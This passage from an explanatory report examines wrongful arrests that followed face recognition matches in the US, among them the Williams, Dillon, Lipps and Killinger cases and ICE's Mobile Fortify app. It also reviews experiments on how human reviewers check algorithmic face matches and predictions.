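By then immigration officers were using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs and returns a name and other details. The app shortens the process described for Pat, because one officer on the street can take the picture, read the result and make the arrest within minutes, with no second examiner, lineup or judge involved.

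Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that officials of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said the officials had also told him that an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated otherwise. If officers do so, review fails because their agency has allowed them to disregard evidence that would reveal an error, not because they are inattentive.

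DHS says the app is lawful and uses a high matching threshold. A high threshold reduces false matches, but a correct match can still lead to a wrongful arrest if the record is out of date, for example because the person has since become a citizen. The technology outlet *404 Media* reported that in an Oregon case, an officer photographed a detained woman twice and the app returned two different names. One case does not establish an error rate, but it shows why officers should consider other evidence.

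In the AI inventory that DHS published in January 2026, both ICE and Customs and Border Protection listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact and already in use. ICE had not finished the impact assessment that OMB's memorandum M-25-21 calls for before deployment, though the deadline for full compliance was still three months away.

Constitutional remedies are also weaker against immigration officers. Before arresting someone, these officers need reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully, a standard that courts generally equate with probable cause. But immigration officials, not judges, sign the warrants for most such arrests. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that the exclusionary rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings, so a challenge like Tolbert's would usually fail there. Section 1983 does not cover federal officers acting under federal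 law, and the Supreme Court has made it very difficult to sue them personally for damages under the Constitution. Someone whom ICE wrongly arrests may be able to sue the US government instead under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which has its own procedures and exceptions.

Opponents are therefore trying other routes. A complaint published by EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, challenges face recognition in Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System under the Privacy Act, a federal law on government records. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to stop the government's use of face surveillance, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*. The bill would end the searches that the old DHS directive would have let continue with a human check.

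## Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

American law mostly leaves it to detectives to test a face match before they ask for a warrant. Outsiders learn how detectives do this mainly from wrongful arrests, because the lawsuits that follow make notes, emails and warrant applications public. The useful questions in each case are who reviewed the match, what evidence contradicted it, what the police told the judge, and which step could have stopped the arrest. Much of the detail comes from the people who are suing, and the police dispute some of it.

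### Robert Williams in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police ran a still from the shop's video through face recognition software, and an analyst picked out an expired driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams, which was ninth on the candidate list. The analyst's report carried a notice that the result was neither a positive identification nor probable cause.

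A Detroit detective put Williams's licence photograph in a lineup of six and had the lineup shown to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She chose Williams. But she had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the video that supplied the probe image, so her choice was only a second comparison with the same footage.

Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Detectives had not asked him beforehand where he was at the time of the theft. He had been driving home from work and had posted a video from his car. When the detectives showed him a still of the thief, he held it beside his face, and one of them said the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later.

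Williams's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) named the city, its police chief and the detective, Donald Bussa, as defendants. Williams alleged that the warrant request did not disclose how poor the image was or that the contractor had not witnessed the theft. Detroit settled in 2024 and adopted its rule on independent evidence.

That rule would have stopped this arrest. So would an interview with Williams, or a lineup shown to somebody who had met the thief.

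### Robert Dillon in Florida

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lives in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Dillon sued in June 2026. This account follows his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed that July, so it is largely allegations.

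The probe image was poor. An officer went to the restaurant the next morning and used a phone to photograph a computer screen playing the surveillance video. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that the police ran the face recognition search on these photographs rather than on stills taken directly from the video.

Officer Scott O'Connell took over the case a week later. The restaurant's manager told him the suspect was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times. O'Connell searched local booking photographs and the county's register of sex offenders but didn't find a suspect. He then sent the pictures to other agencies.

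On 15 December Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied by email. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the search had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. O'Connell could not have told from that score how likely the pictures were to show the same person. According to the complaint, Walters did not tell him how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored, or that the result was only a lead.

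O'Connell called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon denied it, saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from skin cancer running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell again said he was convinced, and according to the complaint he left the call out of the case file.

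Unlike most suspects in these cases, Dillon had a chance to answer before his arrest. But the officer who heard him had already made up his mind, and nobody passed Dillon's answer on to the judge.

In January another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one by one and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Unlike the contractor in Detroit, she had seen the suspect in person, so her choice could have added new evidence, but the police had built the lineup around a lookalike.

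She had also told the police that the man was a regular at the McDonald's, which was a round trip of more than 600 miles for Dillon. Either that statement or her identification of Dillon was very probably wrong, but the warrant application included only the identification.

O'Connell also asked for a search for Dillon's two vehicles in the records of licence plate readers, which are cameras that record passing cars. The readers had not recorded either vehicle in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This alone is fairly weak evidence of innocence, since the cameras do not cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car. Together with the distance and the manager's description of a regular, it should have worried anyone who knew all three facts.

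The police could have made a better check by tracing the suspect's order. He had collected it without placing it at the counter, so he had probably ordered online or on his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe that the account would have been linked to a phone number, an email address or a payment method, and that the police never asked for these details. They might have identified the real suspect without relying on anyone's appearance.

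The police made no entries in the case file for six months. On 31 July 2024 O'Connell submitted the warrant request, and a judge signed the warrant the next day. The request included the 93% score and a statement that the manager had chosen "the same subject identified" by the software. According to the complaint, the request did not mention the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance, the poor image, or that the manager knew the suspect as a regular. A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest.

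Each agency has pointed to somebody else. The Jacksonville Beach police responded that the decision on a warrant belongs solely to the State Attorney's Office. The Jacksonville sheriff said he would probably kick out of his office anyone who brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause. The sheriff of Pinellas County, who runs the statewide system called FACES, said through his office that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to find probable cause solely from a face search. (Dillon's first complaint named FACES as the system used, but the amended one no longer identifies the system and drops the Pinellas sheriff from the case.)

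The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that required human review. Officers had to act on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search results. O'Connell could say he had complied, because he compared the pictures himself and then arranged a lineup. The policy did not specify what evidence such a determination needed, so an officer could satisfy it by looking at the same face again.

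### Angela Lipps in Tennessee and North Dakota

In April and May 2025 a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), West Fargo's police chief said the search identified a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps" and the department passed this on to Fargo police. A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and her Tennessee driver's licence.

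US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee that July while she was babysitting four children (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). She had never been to North Dakota. Her bank records later showed she had been more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the fraud.

Reports differ on how long she was in custody. TechSpot and Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, give six months, while Biometric Update gives five. The most precise dates come from two summaries by the news aggregator Particle.news. *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months* puts the arrest on 14 July and the dismissal of the charges on 24 December, and *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman's Wrongful Jailing* puts her booking into a North Dakota jail on 30 October.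 By these dates, she was held for 108 days in Tennessee, the figure TechSpot also gives, and 55 in North Dakota, a total of 163 days, or a little over five months.

Most of that time passed before anyone asked Lipps for her side. She fought extradition, which kept her in Tennessee longer, but an extradition hearing could not have tested the match properly. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Michigan v. Doran* (1978), the courts of the state holding a prisoner cannot reconsider probable cause once a judge in the other state has found it. They mainly check that the papers are in order and that the prisoner is the person named in them, which Lipps was.

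Fargo police say they did not learn until 5 December that she was in custody. They first interviewed her on 19 December, after her lawyer had found the bank records, which already existed in July. Prosecutors dismissed the charges five days after the interview.

Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that Heck knew that she lived in Tennessee and that she did not match the woman in the video. According to A&E, the complaint lists differences in build, facial features and tattoos. She also alleges that Heck did not disclose that the probe image came from the fake identity card, not the surveillance video. Her public defender had earlier told KFGO, a Fargo radio station, that the search used the video, so the source of the image is in dispute.

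The difference could matter because a forger can put anyone's photograph on a card, perhaps one copied from the internet. If the picture on the card was not of the woman who used it, even a correct match would have led the police to the wrong person.

Police have defended their handling of the case by citing the other officials who approved it. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, pointed out that the State's Attorney's Office had sought the warrant, FindLaw reports. His successor similarly told Fox News that prosecutors and a judge had found probable cause. Zibolski also said detectives had taken steps beyond the match, but the step on record, comparing the video with more pictures of Lipps, again relied on her face.

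Zibolski later conceded that there were "steps we overlooked" and called the case a training issue (Prairie Public, *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review*, 2026). He said that under a new process, a supervisor could suggest further steps before a case goes to prosecutors. That would help if the supervisor asked for bank records or an interview, but not if the supervisor only compared the photographs again. The prosecutors can refile the charges. In December 2026, the city asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*, 2026).

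The radio station KSJB reports that Lipps also came up as a suspect when police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for a woman in a similar fraud. They treated the match as a lead and did not charge her, because they considered it insufficient by itself. Fargo's police built a case on much the same output. The difference suggests that the software's match did not settle the outcome, although this is only one comparison and Fargo may have had more evidence about its own frauds.

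### Jason Killinger in Reno

In September 2023 Jason Killinger, a UPS lorry driver, went into the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, during a break from work. The casino's face recognition software matched him to a man banned for sleeping on the premises. Security staff stopped him and called the police, who arrested him without a warrant or a detective's involvement.

Officer Richard Jager had a match that the casino presented as 100%, but the suspect in front of him had documents in another name. Killinger had a Nevada driver's licence that met federal identity standards. According to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, he also says he tried to show a UPS pay stub and his vehicle registration.

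Jager examined the evidence. His body camera recorded him telling Killinger that he might have a double, but that a reasonable person would conclude from the pictures that they showed one man with "two different IDs with two different names". To Jager, the licence photograph's close resemblance to the banned man looked like proof of a false identity. He came to suspect that someone at Nevada's motor vehicle department was helping Killinger.

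Biometric Update reports that Jager also telephoned his sergeant for a second opinion, and the sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that they could check his fingerprints. Killinger spent hours in handcuffs before the fingerprints proved that he was telling the truth. This independent check worked, but the officers used it only after the arrest, to decide whether to release him.

Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened. He also testified that his department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses. In court filings, the city's lawyers called the casino's software "so reliable" that officers asked the casino to help identify suspects. Jager says he had made many such arrests before, possibly hundreds. If most of those people were banned from the casino, he would have learned to trust the software and would have been unprepared for a lookalike.

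In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. Unlike the Kentucky judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case, she granted qualified immunity for the arrest, but claims against Jager for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence continue. A city can't claim qualified immunity, but it is liable only if its own policy, custom or failure to train officers caused the violation. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) therefore treats training as the central issue. The casino has settled with Killinger separately.

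### Where the checks failed

| | Williams | Dillon | Lipps | Killinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who compared the faces | State police analyst, security contractor | Officer, restaurant manager | Fargo detective | Police officer |
| Evidence against the match | His whereabouts, which nobody asked about | Distance, denial, no plate readings | Bank records; build and tattoos (alleged) | Driver's licence and other documents |
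| What the judge allegedly did not learn | The contractor had seen only the video | The evidence in the row above | The image came from a fake card | No judge before the arrest |
| What could have stopped the arrest | An interview | The restaurant's order records | An interview or bank records | A fingerprint check first |

At least one person looked at the match in every case, so none of these arrests was solely automated in the sense used in European law. Not all the reviewers were careless. O'Connell called his suspect and ordered a plate search, and Jager rang his sergeant. But they did not let the other evidence count against the match. A rule that someone must review the match would have changed little in these four cases, but a rule requiring evidence unrelated to the face would have made the police look for facts that were often easy to get.

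Two earlier cases fit the same description. In one, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019 after an officer confirmed a face recognition match by eye. Parks could prove he was miles away at the time of the crime, but he spent ten days in jail. As in Lipps's account, the probe image came from a fake licence, which the thief had left behind.

In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, where he had never been. In the warrant affidavit, the detective attributed the identification to a "credible source" without telling the judge that the source was a face search. The wording hid the weakness of the evidence, much as "received an identification" did in Cleveland. Reid later settled for $200,000.

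### The *Washington Post*'s review of police files

*Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation by MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), examined whether police commonly arrest people on a match alone, which individual lawsuits can't show. It reviewed records from 23 police departments that kept detailed files on their use of face recognition. Officers in 15 of the departments, across 12 states, had arrested people after a match with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of those 15 departments had policies against this. In one report, an officer described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

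This reporting is better evidence of ordinary practice than the lawsuits, because the reporters did not start from arrests already known to be wrongful. It also shows that a written rule is not enough to make officers look for other evidence.

The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, not arrests, so a department that made one arrest without independent evidence counts the same as one that made them every week. Departments that keep and release detailed records may also make such arrests more or less often than those that don't. And such an arrest is not necessarily wrongful, since many of the people arrested may have been guilty. To find out how often officers make these arrests, researchers would have to follow a random sample of each department's searches to their outcomes.

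### The count of known cases

In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, counted him among 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on face recognition. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists ten states where this has happened. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) refers to over a dozen cases, and News4JAX (2026) to more than two dozen.

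Dillon's complaint helps identify roughly whom the ACLU counts. It names 13 other people with similar arrests, including Porcha Woodruff in Detroit and Jalil Richardson, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office held for nearly three months. Adding Dillon and Killinger makes 15, and their cases cover exactly the ten states on the list.

This group excludes Osorio's arrest in Kentucky and Kylese Perryman's in Minnesota, although the ACLU of Minnesota itself sued on Perryman's behalf after police misidentified him. Including both would raise the count to 17. The total therefore depends on how much the software must have contributed to an arrest for the case to qualify, and on when someone last updated the list.

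The count also lags behind events. Dillon's complaint gives the months of the arrest and the first public report for 12 of the other cases, and half of these took at least 11 months to become public. Police acting for Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2026. A low count for the past two years is therefore not evidence that police have become more careful.

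Other cases may never surface, because the defendant does not know about the search or has pleaded guilty. The complaint also mentions Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 sale of crack cocaine after a search that returned a low confidence score. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the courts denied him the material he wanted in order to challenge it, and a jury convicted him. He is not among the 15, and he may have been guilty, but the count excludes anyone whose wrongful arrest led to a wrongful conviction that still stands.

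For all these reasons, 15 is a minimum. It can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow. According to Dillon's first *Complaint* (2026), Florida's FACES system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year. Comparing 15 known wrongful arrests over several years with that many searches could make wrongful arrests look rarer than they are, because most searches produce no arrest, and for most of the arrests that do follow, nobody outside the case has checked whether the police had the right person.

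The way these cases come to light also limits what they can show about each check. In more than half of the 15, a witness picked the innocent person from a set of photographs, but that isn't the rate at which witnesses choose innocent lookalikes. When a witness rejects the lookalike, the police usually look elsewhere, and there is no arrest to sue over. There is even less record when an analyst discards a bad candidate. West Fargo's decision not to charge Lipps became public only because Fargo arrested her.

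### Whether these are ordinary failures of policing

Police chiefs and software companies often reply that the investigators failed, not the technology. This argument has a lot of merit. Detectives left facts out of affidavits and misread lineups long before they had face recognition, and an anonymous tip naming Dillon could have led to the same photographs and the same warrant. In each of the four cases, an ordinary step such as an interview would probably have exposed the mistake. West Fargo's restraint also supports the argument.

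But a person who gives police a tip usually has a reason to connect the suspect with the crime. Face recognition software can match someone who has no known connection to it. O'Connell found no suspect in local records, and without the match he would have had no reason to consider a fisherman 300 miles away. Lipps in Tennessee and Reid in Georgia also became suspects only because of the software. Better police work could have cleared all three after they were matched.

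Large databases make such suspects easy to produce. FACES held more than 38.5 million pictures in 2022. Suppose that a search uses a threshold that only one in two million comparisons between different people would reach, which is close to the standard that the better of the two John Lennon matches met. A search of the whole database would still return about 19 pictures of strangers, though some might show the same person. Dillon's picture is compared in this way every time somebody searches a database that contains it.

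A face recognition match also makes ordinary mistakes harder to notice. The software picks people who look like the culprit, so a witness is less likely to reject a wrong suspect it finds than one found through a tip, who may look quite different. A figure such as 93% or 100% also looks like a measurement, which gave O'Connell and Jager a reason to discount a denial or a driver's licence that they might otherwise have believed.

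Police files could show how much face recognition software adds to the ordinary risk of arresting the wrong person. Researchers could compare arrests for similar crimes that began with a face search with those that began with a tip, and see how often prosecutors later dropped the charges because the police had the wrong person. If the two rates were about the same, the chiefs would be largely right, and the remedy would be better detective work in general. If face searches led to more mistaken arrests even when detectives took the same further steps, police would need stronger evidence after a match than after a tip.

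## Controlled experiments on people who check machine outputs

Police files rarely show how many wrong matches reviewers stopped, but experiments can measure this because the researchers know the correct answers. Most of these experiments test face matching. In a smaller number, researchers give officials a prediction about someone, such as a defendant's risk of missing a court date, and observe whether the officials follow it.

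### Picking a face from a candidate list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people who check candidate lists for a living. When somebody applies for an Australian passport, software searches existing passport photographs for the same face under another name, and an officer checks the results. The researchers recreated this task with real passport photographs. Participants had 18 seconds to decide which of eight candidates, if any, was the applicant. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest contained only lookalikes.

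The 24 passport officers got 48% of the lists right, although they checked about 60 a day at work. A group of 48 untrained students and members of the public got the same score. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, got 69% right. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and length of service made no difference for officers or examiners.

The examiners picked the wrong person much less often than the others, and this is the kind of error that leads to a wrongful arrest. They overlooked the applicant's photograph about as often as the others did.

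The software made the task harder by searching more than a million photographs, and White and colleagues concluded that a large database supplies closer lookalikes. In an older experiment, where people had assembled the sets of faces by hand, the error rate was only 30%. The photographs in that experiment were also taken minutes apart, while many of the passport pictures were taken years apart, but ageing can't explain the errors on lists that didn't include the applicant.

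People also make mistakes when they see the person face to face. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared people standing in front of them with photographs on identity cards, and accepted 14% of the cards that showed someone else. An officer who compares a suspect on the street with a photograph on a phone has a similar task.

It isn't clear why the examiners did better. The passport office had no formal test for choosing them, but people who are good with faces may have stayed in the job. They also had more training and worked alongside other specialists with whom they could discuss mistakes. Natural ability can matter a lot. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave a candidate-list test to seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise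 faces. The super-recognisers scored 76%, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. With groups this small, the gap between the super-recognisers and the examiners could be due to chance.

Many people who run police face recognition searches have had little training. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. They also describe the benefits of training as small and inconsistent. A law that requires a "trained" reviewer, such as Washington's, may therefore do little to improve accuracy unless someone also tests how well the reviewer can match faces.

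### Showing the reviewer a verdict

White and colleagues did not tell their participants which candidate the software preferred. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested what happens when reviewers see another answer before giving their own. They showed 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. A control group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people". The researchers told some of these volunteers that the labels came from a computer and told the rest that they came from a human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels were often wrong.

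The table shows how often volunteers were at least somewhat certain that the two faces belonged to the same person. The last column applies those rates to the 1,450 candidates in the worked example of 1,000 face searches.

| Label the volunteers saw | Accepted when it was the same person | Accepted when it was two people | Share of accepted candidates who would be offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 62% |
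| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 64% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 56% |

Volunteers thus accepted 25% of the wrong pairs when the label was "same person" and 17% when it was "different people". If an analyst faced 1,000 innocent lookalikes, that difference would put 80 more of them under suspicion. Still, the volunteers declined to confirm 75% of the wrong "same person" labels (their error-catch rate, which includes "not sure" answers) and 28% of the correct ones.

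Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) had also found that wrong labels lowered accuracy, and suggested that labels drew people's attention away from the faces. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, volunteers could tell same from different about equally well with and without a label, but a "same person" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match. If reviewers are already looking at the faces but have lowered their standard, telling them to look harder may not help much.

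The label had the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a human, even though more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. Under the EU AI Act's two-person rule, seeing the first reviewer's "yes" could therefore bias the second reviewer as much as seeing the software's.

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that labels also swayed people more when masks hid part of the face. Police probe images are often blurred or partly in shadow, which could have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test that.

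### Reviewing an accurate system

The labels in Howard and colleagues' experiment were no better than chance, whereas police software is usually right about clear photographs. Carragher and Hancock therefore based their labels on a real algorithm's output in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022). The algorithm made almost no mistakes on their test, so they reversed a few of its correct answers, choosing the pairs it had come closest to getting wrong. In five experiments, people matched faces more accurately with the system than without it, but less accurately than the system did alone. They missed some of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

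In a follow-up study, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) truthfully told 160 Americans that the system would be right 95% of the time. Participants got 82% of pairs right by themselves and 91% when they could see the system's answers. The system made two errors on each set of 40 pairs, while the average participant who reviewed its answers made between three and four.

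People who trusted the system more than themselves improved the most. This is expected when the system is more accurate than nearly everyone who reviews it, and it does not mean that trust makes people good at catching errors. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 95% without catching any errors. A few participants reached 100%, so it was possible to catch both of the system's errors without adding new ones.

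In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues compared the results of the original five experiments with statistical models of ways to combine two sources of advice. Participants did about as well as some of the least efficient models predict. Their own judgement contained useful information, but they did not know when to prefer it to the system's.

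More recent experiments have come closer to working conditions, such as those at a passport desk, where impostors are rare. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) made only 10% of their 160 face pairs mismatches and left the algorithm's answers unaltered. The algorithm got every pair right, and the researchers told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. None of the 110 participants matched its score, because they kept overruling it.

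One group saw only "match" or "mismatch", and the other saw a similarity score with the threshold marked. The two groups were equally good at telling the pairs apart, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more impostors. Participants who saw the score could tell which matches were borderline and were more cautious about those. Hiding the score from a reviewer could therefore remove a useful warning, and Detroit's match report has no space for scores. However, the participants had an explanation of the scale, which a detective reading "93%" may lack.

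Reviewers at a passport desk also work quickly. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system helped most when they had seen the faces for two seconds. When it was wrong, it made their final answers less accurate at all three durations. The researchers had earlier run the experiment with easier faces and found a similar pattern that was not statistically significant, so time pressure may matter mainly when the comparison is hard.

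### Confidence scores and criminal records

Police software may show an analyst a candidate's personal details as well as a score. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of both on 149 Americans recruited online. Each participant saw surveillance pictures of two robbers, with three candidates for each robber. The candidates were presumably innocent people whom the researchers had found through a reverse image search. The researchers randomly assigned them confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 in one task, and one detail each about their past in the other.

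| What participants saw beside the face | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | People who chose this candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 38 of 110 |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 35 of 110 |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 37 of 110 |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 43 of 84 |
| Military service | 3.14 | 19 of 84 |
| In prison at the time of the robbery | 3.22 | 22 of 84 |

A high score made a face look more like the robber's but did not make people more likely to choose it. A criminal record roughly doubled the number who chose that candidate. People may find a story more persuasive than a number. But the scored faces were all white, the faces with biographies were all Black, and most participants were white. Because people find it harder to tell apart faces of another race, participants may have relied more on the biographies.

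The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to notice contradictory evidence. Twenty-two people chose a man who could not have committed the robbery because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants saw the word "prison" and missed the dates. This is plausible because only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. A detective who could lose a case over such a mistake would probably read more carefully. But participants had the information that cleared the man on the same screen as his face, whereas the police in Jacksonville Beach had to piece such information together from several sources.

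In the task with scores, 74% of participants also picked one of the three innocent men when they should have picked nobody, as did 57% in the task with biographies.

Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, also found little effect of scores. They copied the screens of the Italian police's face recognition system, which returns 50 candidates, and tested 180 untrained people. Participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in the list, and could put any candidate beside the original. Similarity percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy. The layout mattered more. When the person was not in the list, participants picked someone innocent 28% of the time if the screen showed a whole grid of faces, and about 40% of the time if it showed one or four at a time.

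Some participants were told to ignore the percentages. Among those who saw one face at a time, people given this instruction made more wrong picks when the person was absent (52%) than people who saw no percentages (24%). This difference could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people and the statistical test for such a pattern fell short of significance. Still, the result is a reason to test an instruction such as "treat the score with caution" before relying on it.

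These influences also affect professionals, whose expertise makes them more accurate but not necessarily less suggestible. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to working examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top, and declared it a match more often whether or not it was one. In another study, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

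### Officials who receive a prediction

A face match is either right or wrong, but officials often have to review predictions, about which they may already have an opinion. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to assess teachers and gave them a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence in front of them. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm any more than the expert.

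In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of the prediction's source. They call this selective adherence: people follow advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe.

They then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. This is possible, but civil servants may also differ from other citizens in ways unrelated to the scandal. Repeating the experiment years later, or in a country without such a scandal, would help separate the two explanations.

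In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations agreed with what an officer would intuitively do and others did not, and some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the ones that matched their own judgement, a pattern known as selective adherence. Explanations made no difference to their trust.

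Selten and colleagues find this somewhat hopeful because officers who don't follow a system blindly may correct its mistakes. But officers will mainly correct the mistakes that look wrong, and a wrong face match usually looks right. An officer who follows only plausible matches may therefore accept almost as many wrong ones as an officer who follows them all.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) also tested explanations, on retired police officers and members of the public who used a predictive policing system. Combining text and pictures increased the officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. None of the explanations helped people to trust the system only when trust was warranted. These two experiments give little support to the idea that an explanation makes police better at catching errors, though the European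 rules that require reviewers to understand an output may be worthwhile for other reasons.

The largest experiment on oversight of discriminatory systems comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a version of the system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair.

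The European Commission has described this result in two ways. It first reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (European Commission, 2024) and later stressed that they followed fair and unfair advice alike (European Commission, 2025). Both can be true, since people may follow two systems equally often without following either very often. The overseers did not reject the discriminatory advice more often than the fair advice. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, whereas human oversight alone had not reduced it.

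Only one kind of experiment in this field has used real cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime if released. A judge saw the score in a randomly chosen share of cases and decided the rest without it. In the early data, the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

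Researchers can't tell from a small effect whether the judge checked the score well. The judge may have ignored the score or reached the same conclusion from the same criminal record. Researchers also can't count errors directly, as they can with faces, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah to compare decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The paper defines "release" as a decision not to require cash bail, and warns that a defendant may remain in custody for other reasons. Such a trial can therefore show that a score changed a judge's order without showing that it changed how many people left custody.

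### When a person improves on the machine

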